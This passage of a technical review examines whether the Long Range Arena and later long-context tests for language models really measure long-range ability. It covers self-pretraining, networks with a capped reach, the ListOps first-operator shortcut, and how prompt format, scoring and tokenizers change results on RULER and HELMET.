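| Transformer with rotary encoding, self-pretrained | 84.86 | 86.21 |

They conclude that Pythia generally does worse than their own Transformer without pretraining. The gap comes mostly from Path-X, on which they did not run Pythia because of the cost. On the other five tasks the two are almost level, and Pythia is ahead on Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder.

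Pythia's larger deficit, 13 points over five tasks, is against the self-pretrained Transformer. Amos and colleagues attribute Pythia's weak results to a mismatch between its training data, which was English text split into pieces of words, and LRA's single characters, pixels and nested lists. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and design, and the experiment does not include a self-pretrained Pythia. A data mismatch also doesn't easily explain the gains on individual tasks, since pretraining on the Pile added 14.1 points on Text and 14.9 on Image, where knowledge of English is useless.

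An outside corpus therefore has benefits but creates a new problem for comparing architectures. Its effect depends on how closely it resembles each task, so a different corpus might have favoured different tasks.

### Extra compute

A self-pretrained model trains for longer, which could explain its higher score. To control for this, Amos and colleagues trained the models without pretraining until their validation scores stopped improving or their training loss stopped falling. They also fixed the total number of passes over the training data, at 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and varied the share spent on self-pretraining. Spending 20% of the passes on self-pretraining raised the Transformer's score from 75.04% to 84.45% on Image and from 79.08% to 90.20% on Text. S4 lost 0.7 points on Image and gained two on Text. A pass takes about as long in both phases. Coser and colleagues measured 48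 seconds for pretraining on Image and 56 for fine-tuning.

The check is convincing for these two tasks. It might have turned out worse on Pathfinder, judging by how accuracy in Coser and colleagues' runs depended on the number of pretraining passes:

| Passes of self-pretraining | ListOps | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 67 |
| 1 | 48 | 56 | 69 |
| 10 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| 100 | 55 | 71 | 73 |
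| 200 | 56 | 72 | 85 |

ListOps and Image get nearly all the benefit from ten passes of pretraining, but Pathfinder gets two thirds of its gain from the second hundred passes. Pretraining would have helped Pathfinder much less if it had been limited to a small share of a fixed budget.

Transformers and S4 reach similar accuracy on Path-X, but the Transformers were allowed far more compute. On Path-X and Speech Commands, they could train for up to five days on four processors, 20 times the limit for S4.

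### Speech Commands and attention in blocks

S4's lead shrank less on some tasks outside LRA. The speech results below use the 35-word version of Speech Commands as raw audio.

| Task | S4's lead, no pretraining | S4's lead, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, two-directional | 9.15 (96.08 against 86.93) | 5.03 (96.52 against 91.49) |
| Speech, causal | 9.05 (93.60 against 84.55) | 8.96 (95.09 against 86.13) |
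| CIFAR-10 in colour | 11.72 (91.13 against 79.41) | 1.38 (91.67 against 90.29) |

Amos and colleagues write in their 2025 extended abstract that self-pretraining substantially narrowed the gap on speech and colour images. This is true for the images and partly true for the bidirectional speech models, but the gap for causal speech models hardly changed. On a set of medical signals, where both designs were already nearly perfect, self-pretraining made the Transformer slightly worse.

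The speech gap may be partly due to how the Transformer handled long inputs. Full attention over 16,000 items was too computationally demanding, so Amos and colleagues split the speech clips into blocks of 4,000 samples and the Path-X drawings into blocks of 4,096 pixels. Each block could attend only to itself and its direct neighbours. Both inputs have four blocks, so information from the first block needs three layers to reach the last. The models had four or five layers, which is enough in principle, but full attention could connect them in one layer.

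The claim that an unmodified Transformer can match S4 therefore strictly applies only to inputs of about 4,000 items or fewer. We don't know whether full attention would close the speech gap, because there is no run to compare. The Path-X score of 92.98% suggests that blocks alone don't prevent good results. Raw audio may suit S4's long filters better.

### Why labels alone teach attention so little

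To investigate what self-pretraining changes inside the model, Coser and colleagues first froze all attention weights at their random starting values and trained the other weights on the labels, with no pretraining. Accuracy stayed the same on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on Image. Pathfinder was the only task where accuracy fell, from 67.2% to chance.

This weakens the 2020 comparison, which used such scores to rank different kinds of attention. If random attention does as well as trained attention, the score is little evidence of how well a design can connect distant items. That would also help explain why the eight kinds of attention in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* hardly differed on LRA's text tasks.

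In single-layer models, almost all of the gain came from the query and key weights, which determine the attention scores. On Image, Coser and colleagues got 48.6% without pretraining and 60.3% with it. Copying only the pretrained query and key weights gave 60.7%, while copying all the other weights gave 50.2%. In deeper models, they also had to copy the input layer and the normalization weights to get most of the benefit.

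The pretrained weights made each item attend mainly to nearby items. Building in a similar preference by hand, with a penalty that grows with distance, helped less. Without pretraining, replacing the usual position encoding with this penalty raised accuracy on Image from 50.1% to 56.4% but lowered it to chance on Pathfinder. Self-pretraining with the usual encoding reached 72.2% on Image and 85.1% on Pathfinder.

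They also give a mathematical reason why labels may fail to teach such a pattern. Suppose all attention scores start out equal, so that every item gives each of the $L$ items a weight of $1/L$. Now shift the scores slightly towards a pattern $\Delta$, by setting $s_{ij} = \alpha\Delta_{ij}$ with a small $\alpha$. The weights become approximately

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{L} + \frac{\alpha}{L}\left(\Delta_{ij} - \bar{\Delta}_i\right),$$

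where $\bar{\Delta}_i$ is the average of row $i$. The classifier averages the outputs over all positions, so item $j$ counts with a total weight of $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i a_{ij}$. If every column of $\Delta$ adds up to zero, this total remains $1/L$. The classifier's input is then unchanged, to a first approximation, and the labels give training no reason to move towards the pattern.

A preference for neighbours is roughly such a pattern, because each item gains as much attention from nearby items as it loses from distant ones. The reconstruction loss does depend on it, since the average of a pixel's neighbours usually predicts that pixel better than the average of the whole picture. The argument covers only the start of training in a simplified model, and Coser and colleagues present the problem it describes as one possible obstacle among several.

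Coser and colleagues disagree somewhat with Amos and colleagues about why self-pretraining helps. Amos and colleagues found that most of their models fitted the training examples almost perfectly without pretraining, and concluded that self-pretraining improves generalization to new examples. In Coser and colleagues' one-layer models on Image, self-pretraining raised training accuracy from 69% to 93%, which points to a problem with optimization. Both can be right, because generalization accounts for more of the gain in deeper models. In Coser and colleagues' three-layer models, training accuracy rose by only 8 points and held-out accuracy by 22.

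Pretraining on a different task helped a little. Three-layer models reached 57% on Image after pretraining on Pathfinder drawings, compared with 50% without pretraining and 72% after pretraining on Image itself. Pretraining on Image improved Pathfinder by only one point. Most of the benefit in deeper models therefore comes from pretraining on the task's own data.

### Self-pretraining and LRA's rules

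LRA lets papers copy its published scores for comparison only if their own models are not pretrained. Amos and colleagues break this rule by listing the 2020 scores alongside those of their self-pretrained Transformers. Their models saw no outside data, so the breach is harmless in that respect. They also changed how the model combines its outputs into one answer, which mattered most on Path-X. Without pretraining, however, the small Transformer did not score above chance on that task with any method of combining outputs.

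A Transformer beats S4 by 86.21 to 86.09, but only the Transformer was pretrained. When both are trained the same way, S4 leads by 11.8 points without pretraining and by less than one point with it. The larger gap is relevant to someone who will train a mid-sized model on labels alone, and the smaller one to someone who can pretrain.

Self-pretraining also makes LRA take more compute, although the benchmark was meant to be practical for small groups. Coser and colleagues use 200 passes of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning, three times as many passes as ordinary training. On ListOps this takes about 95 hours on one processor instead of 32. Ten passes of pretraining would add only about three hours, and gave 55% accuracy instead of 56%. A separate pretraining phase may not even be necessary, since Miralles-González and colleagues reached a similar five-task average, 85.69 against 84.86, with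 other changes to training.

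## How far models must look to score well on the Long Range Arena

With self-pretraining, Transformers matched S4 on LRA, but it was still unclear whether either model needs distant information to do well. In January 2025, Miralles-González and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks with short filters, which can't combine distant items because their receptive field is small and fixed.

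### Networks with a capped reach

With $n$ layers of filters of size $K$, a network has a reach of

$$r = n \lfloor K/2 \rfloor$$

items in each direction. After the last layer, the network averages its outputs over all positions, and a classifier turns the average into an answer. The networks had four layers for Text and Retrieval and six for the other tasks. The comparison is with MEGA, which combines attention with a moving average that fades with distance and had the best LRA scores at the time.

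| Filter size | Reach on Text and Retrieval | Text | Retrieval | Reach on the other tasks | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 12 | 46.63 | 51.80 | 45.24 |
| 7 | 12 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 18 | 49.05 | 51.42 | 49.26 |
| 11 | 20 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 30 | 64.47 | 51.56 | 50.59 |
| 21 | 40 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 60 | 70.25 | 52.01 | 52.28 |
| 31 | 60 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 90 | 79.84 | 51.20 | 52.93 |
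| 61 | 120 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 180 | 83.62 | 72.28 | 52.73 |
| MEGA | Whole input | 90.43 | 91.25 | Whole input | 90.44 | 96.01 | 63.14 |

The results on the two text tasks are the strongest evidence against LRA as a test of long-range dependencies. With a filter size of 5, each output depends on only 17 bytes, or about three English words, yet the network scores within 1.5 points of MEGA on Text and within one point on Retrieval. With a filter size of 7, it slightly beats MEGA on Text. Larger filters lower both scores, probably because the extra weights make the network overfit.

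On Image, a reach of 12 pixels is less than half a row, so the network can't compare a pixel with the one below it. It scores 46.63%, still above the 42.44% of the 2020 Transformer. The score rises steadily with reach, to 83.62% at 180 pixels, or less than six rows.

On Pathfinder, by contrast, the network does no better than guessing with a reach of up to 90 pixels, just under three rows. At 180 pixels it scores 72.28%, far below MEGA. Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that Pathfinder relies least on very short-range dependencies.

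They also give each score as a percentage of MEGA's, which makes weak results on yes-or-no questions look better than they are. On Pathfinder, 51.80% accuracy counts as 54% of MEGA's score, although it is close to guessing. Counting only accuracy above chance is more informative. By this measure, the smallest filters achieve 96% of MEGA's gain on Text and 98% on Retrieval, while the largest achieve 92% on Image, 80% on ListOps and 48% on Pathfinder. The ListOps figure is still too high, because a model can score well above the 10% chance level without working out any nested list.

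### The ListOps shortcut

The outermost operator, which comes first in the input, is a strong clue to the answer to a ListOps question. If it is MIN, the answer is usually 0. For example, the smallest of eight random digits is 0 in $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$ of cases. For the same reason, the answer is usually 9 if the operator is MAX, while 4 is the most likely answer for MEDIAN. Only the sum modulo 10 makes all ten answers about equally likely.

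Miralles-González and colleagues calculated how well a model could do with this knowledge alone. Always answering 0, or always answering 9, gives about 17% accuracy. Answering 0, 4 or 9 according to the first operator gives about 36%. These figures match the 2020 table, where four models scored 16–18% and the other seven scored 34–37%.

The gap between the groups may therefore only reflect whether a model had learned to use the first symbol. This shortcut is a simpler explanation than that of Tay and colleagues, who took scores above 10% as a sign that the models were learning the task. It also explains the low scores of Performer and the Linear Transformer without assuming they are especially weak at nested structure. However, the evidence for it is that the scores match, not an analysis of the 2020 models' individual answers.

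Miralles-González and colleagues examined a Transformer with about 63% accuracy and found that it improved on the shortcut for MIN, MAX and MEDIAN, apparently by learning when to rule out the most common answer and move its guess up or down. It was still guessing on sums. If the four operators are equally common in first place, this means about 81% accuracy on the other three and 10% on sums. Every item in the outer list affects a sum, whereas a single 0 settles a MIN list, so the model fails on the questions that most clearly require the whole input. The researchers could not determine how much of the improvement from 36% to 63% comes from local patterns.

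*LapMerge* (2026), which presents a token-merging method, notes that a single token at the very beginning of a ListOps input can change the result. That token alone is also enough to get more than a third of the answers right.

### Matching the best models without a pretraining phase

If LRA mostly rewards local patterns, Transformers may have done badly because they had to learn these patterns from too few examples. To test this, Miralles-González and colleagues gave a Transformer more varied training data. For Image, they used standard data augmentation. For ListOps, they shuffled the items within each list, which doesn't change the answer. For Pathfinder, they trained on the easy, intermediate and hard drawings together and tested on hard ones. This tripled the number of examples, so they cut the number of passes over the data from 200 to 67 to keep the amount of training the same.

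For the text tasks, they hid 30% of the bytes and trained the model to restore them while it learned the labels:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{labels}} + \text{loss}_{\text{hidden bytes}}.$$

Amos and colleagues had used a similar objective in a separate pretraining phase. Training on this objective and the labels together saves computation and avoids a separate switch to the labels, during which the model could lose what it learned in pretraining.

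The table shows results for Transformers with three kinds of position encoding and for gMLP, a model without attention. The first column of scores comes from a Transformer trained without these techniques.

| Task | Rotary, ordinary training | Learned positions | Sinusoidal positions | Rotary | gMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 58.84 | 67.87 | 85.52 | 88.15 | 89.89 |
| Pathfinder | 67.09 | 90.48 | 92.81 | 96.28 | 97.26 |
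| Text | 69.73 | 64.49 | 88.47 | 90.33 | 89.94 |
| Retrieval | 85.34 | 83.31 | 87.06 | 90.80 | 90.37 |
| ListOps | 43.90 | 41.30 | 47.55 | 62.90 | 62.45 |
| Average | 64.98 | 69.49 | 80.28 | 85.69 | 85.98 |

The training techniques raised the rotary Transformer's average by almost 21 points, to within 0.6 points of MEGA's published 86.25. They gave no similar benefit to models with a built-in preference for nearby items. MEGA fell to 85.15, possibly because the researchers didn't reproduce its original optimization settings exactly. S4 rose from 84.03 to 84.19, and the related S5 fell from 85.21 to 84.61.

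Position encoding mattered almost as much. With learned positions, each position has its own list of numbers, and the model has to learn from the data that positions 500 and 501 are neighbours. The model with learned positions scored 64.49% on Text, about the same as the 2020 Transformer, despite better training. Sinusoidal encoding uses fixed waves of different lengths, which make it easier to tell how far apart two items are. It raised the Text score by 24 points. Rotary encoding added another two to four points on most tasks and 15 on ListOps.

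In 2023, Li and colleagues found that very long filters work well on LRA if the number of parameters grows more slowly than the input length and the filter's weights fade with distance. gMLP imposes neither condition, since each of its filters is as long as the input and training sets every weight freely. Its average of 85.98 is still higher than those of the state space models S4 and S5. Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that the restrictions in state space models helped them learn from limited data but did not give them better long-range ability.

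This is convincing for the five tasks, with one qualification. Each gMLP layer has only two different filters (four on ListOps), which the model repeats across 256 features. The filters can take any shape, but having so few of them also limits how much the model can memorize.

### What the capped networks leave open

The capped networks still receive information from the whole input, because they average over all positions before answering:

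$$\hat{y} = f\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i\right), \qquad h_i \text{ depends only on } x_{i-r}, \dots, x_{i+r}.$$

The cap limits which items can interact, but items too far apart to interact can still affect the answer. On Text, the network can detect "dreadful" in one place and "boring" 3,000 bytes later, and the average combines the two. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on Text without relating distant bytes to each other, but not that it could do so from a short stretch of the review.

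In 2020, the local attention baseline scored 52.98% on Text, almost 36 points less than the network with a reach of eight bytes. The gap suggests how much the averaging matters, because Tay and colleagues took the answer from one special token instead of an average. With attention only inside blocks, that token would have had no access to most of the review. Differences in training and position encoding probably contributed to the gap too.

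Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much an average over the whole input can improve accuracy on a task where the best possible accuracy is known. The task was to label each of 4,096 positions with one of two classes from noisy evidence. When the labels rarely changed along the sequence, the best possible accuracy was 0.976. A network whose filters reached only nine positions scored 0.967, although no model limited to nine positions could do much better than 0.548. The network got the rest of its information through a normalization step that averages over the whole sequence.

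This works best when the same answer holds throughout the input. For sequences with $n$ expected label changes, Tian derives that the average alone gives an accuracy of about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

which is 63% for ten changes. A film review resembles the easy case, since most of its sentences usually lean the same way. Pathfinder doesn't, because averaging many local views of dashes does not reveal which dashes belong to one path.

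Tian's finding is also a reason to check the capped networks. They use layer normalization, which in its usual Transformer form works on each position separately. If theirs averages along the sequence instead, information leaks between positions and the calculated reach is wrong. The chance-level scores on Pathfinder make a large leak unlikely but don't rule it out.

Miralles-González and colleagues did not run Path-X because they lacked the computing resources. This is a serious gap, since Pathfinder, the smaller version of Path-X, was the one task on which short reach clearly lowered scores. *WaveSSM* (2026) presents a state space model with a strong preference for local patterns. The model beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, but none of its variants could handle Path-X, and some could not handle Pathfinder either. The paper suggests a trade-off between favoring local patterns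 and handling very long-range dependencies, which fits the results of the capped networks well.

Even on Path-X, though, a model can fail for lack of short-range structure. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* got S4D-Lin, which had failed the task in 2022, to learn it by raising the largest initial step size from 0.01 to 0.1 and leaving the smallest unchanged. Larger step sizes suit shorter distances, and the paper calculates that the model needs one of at least $2/128 \approx 0.015$, where 128 is the width of the drawing. The earlier model apparently had a long enough memory but could not connect each pixel well with the one directly below it.

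That distance of 128 exists only because the program reads the picture row by row. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that a long-range dependency is a property of a task and its layout together. It calls the dependency a mirage if another layout removes it and allows a simpler rule that generalizes better. By this definition, much of the distance in Image is probably a mirage, since ordinary convolutional networks do very well on the two-dimensional picture. The path tasks are less clear because, although the layout changes how far apart two neighbouring dashes are, the two circles can still lie at opposite ends of the drawing.

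Strong models also don't necessarily use a short-range solution when one exists. *mGRADE* (Torchet, Metzner and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of what a strong model learns. The model combines a recurrent memory with filters that learn which earlier positions to read, up to 256 steps back on the image tasks. On Image, where it scored 87.1%, the filters settled around 32, 64 and 96 steps back, which are the pixels one, two and three rows above. On Pathfinder, where it scored 94.9%, the positions were spread much more widely over the available range.

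They also trained versions with only one of the two parts. On Image, the filters alone reached 86.2% and the recurrent memory alone 66.0%. On ListOps, the memory did better, with 62.5% to the filters' 43.8%. This suggests that the last ten points on ListOps, which the capped networks never reached, depend on a memory without a fixed limit. Neither part learned Pathfinder alone, even though six layers of filters spanning 256 steps could reach across the whole picture, so failing Pathfinder does not prove that a model's reach is too short. Torchet and colleagues used the settings they had tuned for the full model, and the partial versions might do better with their own.

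### Measuring what a model does and what a task needs

Capping a model's reach is a much more useful way to judge a benchmark than measuring attention span, because a cap can show directly that a given score doesn't require distant interactions. LRA's attention span was long on every task, which seems to contradict the finding that a reach of 12 bytes is enough for Text, but the span only describes one trained Transformer.

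Later measures for models without attention have the same limitation as the span. *MS-SSM* (2025) measures how strongly each output changes with each earlier input, averages the distances between them weighted by these changes, and treats a longer average as a sign of better long-range ability. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) also measures how much distant tokens affect a model's output, but finds that models that fail on inputs longer than their training texts are strongly affected by distant tokens. Strong influence from distant tokens can therefore be a fault, and neither measure is meaningful without a check on whether that influence improves the answers.

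*MesaNet* (2025) also applied the cap to language benchmarks, varying how many preceding tokens a model could attend to. A window of only four gave competitive scores on many of them. On benchmarks where a larger window barely raised the score, all the recurrent models in the comparison scored about the same. The paper adds that some of these benchmarks may be too hard for the models, which would make their scores mostly noise. Scores that stay flat as the window grows are therefore good evidence of a short-range task only if they are well above chance.

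### Tasks with a set distance

Miralles-González and colleagues recommend building a new benchmark from simplified artificial languages, in which the designer controls how far back a model must look. They consider natural language inconvenient because it is hard to find text tasks that require distant information but need little compute. They would also standardize augmentation and similar techniques, so that scores don't mix long-range ability with the ability to learn from few examples.

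*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) has the cleanest design, which changes how far back a model must look and little else. It uses two sets of random sequences of the same length $N$. In one, each symbol appears twice in a row, so the model only has to look back one step. In the other, the second half repeats the first, so the model has to look back exactly $N/2$ steps, and only the second half counts towards the loss. Because the symbols are random, a model can't guess the answers in the second set from nearby symbols, so there is no equivalent of the ListOps shortcut.

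Controlling how far models must look doesn't make a test informative if they can't do the task at all. *Pointer* (2025) tested a new model and a Transformer on copying a string after gaps of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Both scored around 5%, and the paper describes their accuracy as consistent across distances. It also cites a fall in training loss from 3.13 to 2.99 as a sign of effective learning. But guessing evenly among 20 symbols would give about the same loss and 5% accuracy, so most likely neither model learned to copy at any distance.

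Other designs change the difficulty along with the distance. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) generates strings of the letters A, B and C in which each letter depends on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. There are three possible histories to learn with one letter and $3^8 = 6{,}561$ with eight, so a lower score at eight could come from the longer distance or the larger number of histories. The study reduces this problem by also testing models that receive the full rule in the prompt. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) has language models carry out a procedure in which each step uses a result from a set number of steps earlier. It compares each model's scores with its own score at a distance of one, and finds that most models get progressively worse as the distance grows.

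Researchers can also measure the effect of distance in ordinary language modelling. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) takes pairs of adjacent tokens that occur twice and groups the model's loss by the distance between the two occurrences. As a baseline, it measures the loss with the earlier occurrence replaced by random tokens. An ordinary Transformer benefited from the earlier occurrence even at large distances, while a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory did much worse as the distance grew.

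Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, show why perplexity can't replace such tests. If each token in a text depends only on the previous $W$ tokens, a model that remembers exactly $W$ tokens predicts the text perfectly at any length, but can only guess when asked about a random symbol from $W + 1$ steps ago. They tested this with a real model that keeps 2,048 tokens in memory using StreamingLLM, which retains only the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Its perplexity was only 4% higher after 128,000 tokens than after 2,000. When it had to recall one of four random values, it was right 97–98% of the time while the value was still in memory, but 26% of the time at twice that distance, where guessing gives 25%. Doubling the memory raised the 26% to 91%.

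A benchmark designer has to control how much a model must remember as well as how far back it must look. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, constructed two families of number sequences in which the link between any two items weakens with distance in the same way. In one family, the information that the first half of a sequence gives about the second grows as a power of the sequence's length, and in the other it grows only as the logarithm. If the power is 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 items multiplies this information by ten in the first family and by about two in the second. A model therefore has to remember far more in the first family, even though a test of pairs of items would find no difference. Using a large language model to estimate probabilities, Chen and colleagues found that PG-19 and Wikipedia resemble the first family over thousands of tokens. A task that requires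 remembering only one distant symbol may therefore fail to expose the limits of models with small memories.

Two projects aim to turn such controls into shared benchmarks. *SymSeqBench* (2025) is an open-source tool that generates rule-based sequences of adjustable complexity for comparing different kinds of neural networks. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a challenge in which teams compare Transformers, state space models and hybrids on artificial sequences whose statistics match those of human language.

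LRA is still in use. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (November 2026) reported scores on its Text and ListOps tasks, averaged over five training runs, as evidence of long-range modelling, alongside a test of finding a fact in long inputs. But a network with a reach of 12 bytes does as well as MEGA on Text, and the first symbol alone is enough to score 36% on ListOps.

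## Long-context tests for large language models

The Long Range Arena trains small models from scratch on each task. Since 2023, many claims about long-range ability have concerned already trained language models that accept prompts of about 128,000 tokens to a million or more. Researchers test these models without training them on the task, by putting a long text and a question into one prompt and scoring the answer. These tests are closer to what users need, because the answer may depend on a sentence 100,000 tokens back. However, they have the same four faults as the earlier comparisons.

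### How the main tests work

The simplest long-context test is needle-in-a-haystack, which Kamradt published in 2023. A program inserts one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long filler text (the haystack), such as a collection of essays, and the model has to report the sentence's content. The test is easy to run and works with text of any length.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, extended the idea to 13 tasks. Some add decoy needles or require the model to find several needles at once. In variable tracking, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the filler, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. In other tasks, the model has to find the most common words in a long list, so it has to use nearly the whole input. Others hide the passage that answers a question among unrelated passages.

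Hsieh and colleagues also defined an effective length, the longest input at which a model's average score stays above 85.6%, which is what Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had a claimed context length of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of 64,000. LWM, an open model with a claimed context length of a million tokens, did not reach the threshold even at 4,000. But between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, LWM's score fell by only 17 points (from 82.3% to 65.0%), while Llama 3.1's fell by 30 (from 96.5% to 66.6%). Effective length therefore partly measures general ability, and LWM misses the threshold mainly because its score is already low at 4,000 tokens.

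Other tests use real documents. *LongBench* (2023) has 21 tasks in English and Chinese, and *L-Eval* (2023) is a similar collection with its own scoring methods. Both are largely assembled from older datasets such as Qasper and GovReport, according to *ALPBench* (2026). Hsieh and colleagues put the average length of texts in the two collections at about 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 harder multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Typical texts are far shorter than the maximum. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) gives median lengths between 25,000 and 71,000 words for five of the six categories, and 167,000 for code repositories.

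*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, from looking up planted facts to summarizing novels, at five input lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

### Which tests developers chose to report

Yen and colleagues first surveyed the published evaluations of twelve long-context models. Most developers reported synthetic tasks, chiefly the needle test, sometimes with an arbitrary selection of other datasets. The survey found no developer-reported results for Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 on the realistic public datasets it tracked. Google did test Gemini 1.5 on realistic tasks, but with private data. Some developers of models without instruction training relied on perplexity, which distant text barely affects unless the score covers only the tokens that depend on that text. Tay and colleagues had complained about a similar situation in 2020.

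Yen and colleagues then checked whether the popular tests predict results on realistic ones. They ranked 35 models on each task at 128,000 tokens and computed rank correlations, where 1 means that two tasks rank the models identically. The needle test never correlated above 0.8 with a realistic task, and RULER's average stayed below 0.85. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any test separates those. The needle test gave most models either a perfect score or nearly zero, so it could not distinguish among the good ones.

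| Model, at 128,000 tokens | Needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

Newer models have overtaken all four, but the table shows how much a developer could hide, even unintentionally, by publishing only the first column. Among the realistic tasks, scores for learning a new labelling scheme from thousands of examples correlated poorly with scores in the other categories, and several open models beat the closed ones at it.

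A single task can decide a ranking, as ListOps did in the Long Range Arena. Yen and colleagues tested models on nine tasks from ∞Bench, a 2024 collection with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.7 and the much larger 70B version averaged 43.7. The 70B model scored 2.6 at finding the value for a given key in a long list, where the 8B model scored 55.0. Without that task, the 70B model leads 48.9 to 45.6.

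### The same test, prepared differently

Yen and colleagues also reran RULER with the original scripts, so it is possible to compare two runs of one test at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Hsieh and colleagues | Yen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 75.8 |

Gemini leads Llama 70B by 28 points in the first run and trails it by ten in the second. One known difference is that Yen and colleagues filled RULER's two question-answering tasks with passages from a search engine, which are harder to ignore than random ones. But two tasks out of 13 can lower an average by at most 15 points, and the Llama models improved, so something else must have lowered Gemini's score. On the plain needle test in the second study, Gemini scored 96% at 32,000 tokens and 34% at 64,000. Such a sudden drop looks more like refused or blocked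 answers than a gradual decline in recall. A reader who saw only one of the two runs could be misled about how the models compare.

The format of the prompt matters nearly as much. Yen and colleagues compared prompts with no worked examples to prompts with two, averaging over three random seeds. On questions about novels, GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 29.8 without examples and 48.6 with them. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 36.1 and 36.6, so it beat GPT-4o only when the prompts had no examples. Examples can also lower scores. On a lookup task, an earlier version of GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 36.7 when given them.

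Instructions and the program that extracts the answer can have a still larger effect. On ∞Bench's multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.2% with the original code and 42.0% with HELMET's. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 2.2% is a poor measure of what the model had understood. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 67.2% to 49.0%, and its lead over the smaller model shrank from 65 percentage points to 7.

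The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. Many tests score summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. On summaries of legal cases, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.7 with ROUGE and GPT-4o scored 23.8. Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check each summary against the main points of a human-written one, which gave Llama 38.8 and GPT-4o 53.5. Their method also handles obvious failures better. A Mistral model that repeated one sentence hundreds of times scored 12.3 with ROUGE and zero with the new method. The new scores agreed well with human judgments on a small sample, but the sampled summaries came from Gemini and Llama, so the check could not show whether GPT-4o is too generous to its own summaries.

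Long documents often have to be cut. Yen and colleagues cut them at the end, whereas *HeadMem* (2026), which tests a way of compressing a model's memory, removes the middle. More than half of the novels for ∞Bench's question-answering task exceed 128,000 tokens, so they lose their endings even at HELMET's greatest length. GPT-4o's score for summaries of novels rose from 13.6 with 8,000 tokens of the book to 32.9 with 128,000, because less of the book was missing. Over the same range, its score for ranking passages fell from 86.9 to 50.0, since more passages mean more chances to pick a wrong one. Its average over all seven categories barely moved, from 65.5 to 64.8, so the average alone doesn't show these effects of length.

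The filler text also affects scores. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B could retrieve a number planted among essays almost perfectly, but its score dropped by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the filler consisted entirely of sentences similar to the planted one. Asking for eight planted numbers instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points.

Researchers still change the tests. *HeadMem* uses six of LongBench's 21 tasks and sets aside a fifth of their examples for tuning. On NoLiMa, a newer needle test, it uses 290 samples at each length instead of the original 7,540. If the samples were independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be about 2.9 points with 290 samples and 0.6 with 7,540. The samples reuse the same 58 questions, so the true uncertainty is larger in both cases.

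### How much text is 128,000 tokens?

Because tokenizers split text differently, equal numbers of tokens can contain different amounts of text:

$$\text{characters} = \text{tokens} \times \text{average characters per token}.$$

Suppose tokenizer A averages 4.0 characters per token on English prose and tokenizer B averages 4.8. A window of 128,000 tokens then holds 512,000 characters for A and 614,400 for B, a difference of roughly 17,000 words. A novel of 600,000 characters fits in B's window, but only about the first six-sevenths of it fits in A's. The gap can be much wider in other languages, because a tokenizer built mainly from English text may use a token or more for every Chinese character, while one built for Chinese often combines several characters into one token.

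HELMET measures length in Llama 2 tokens for every model it tests, while *CLongEval* (2024), a Chinese test, uses InternLM2 tokens, so "100,000 tokens" is a different amount of text in each. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring length in characters, from 10,000 to a million, and LongBench v2 counts words.

"K" can also mean different things: Yen and colleagues take 128K to mean 131,072 tokens, while GPT-4o's stated limit was 128,000. They could test GPT-4o at that length presumably because its tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens than Llama 2's. Tokenizer differences may also partly explain why both Llama 3.1 models did better in their RULER run than in the original one. If the original run counted 128K in each model's own tokens, Llama 3.1 had to read more text there.

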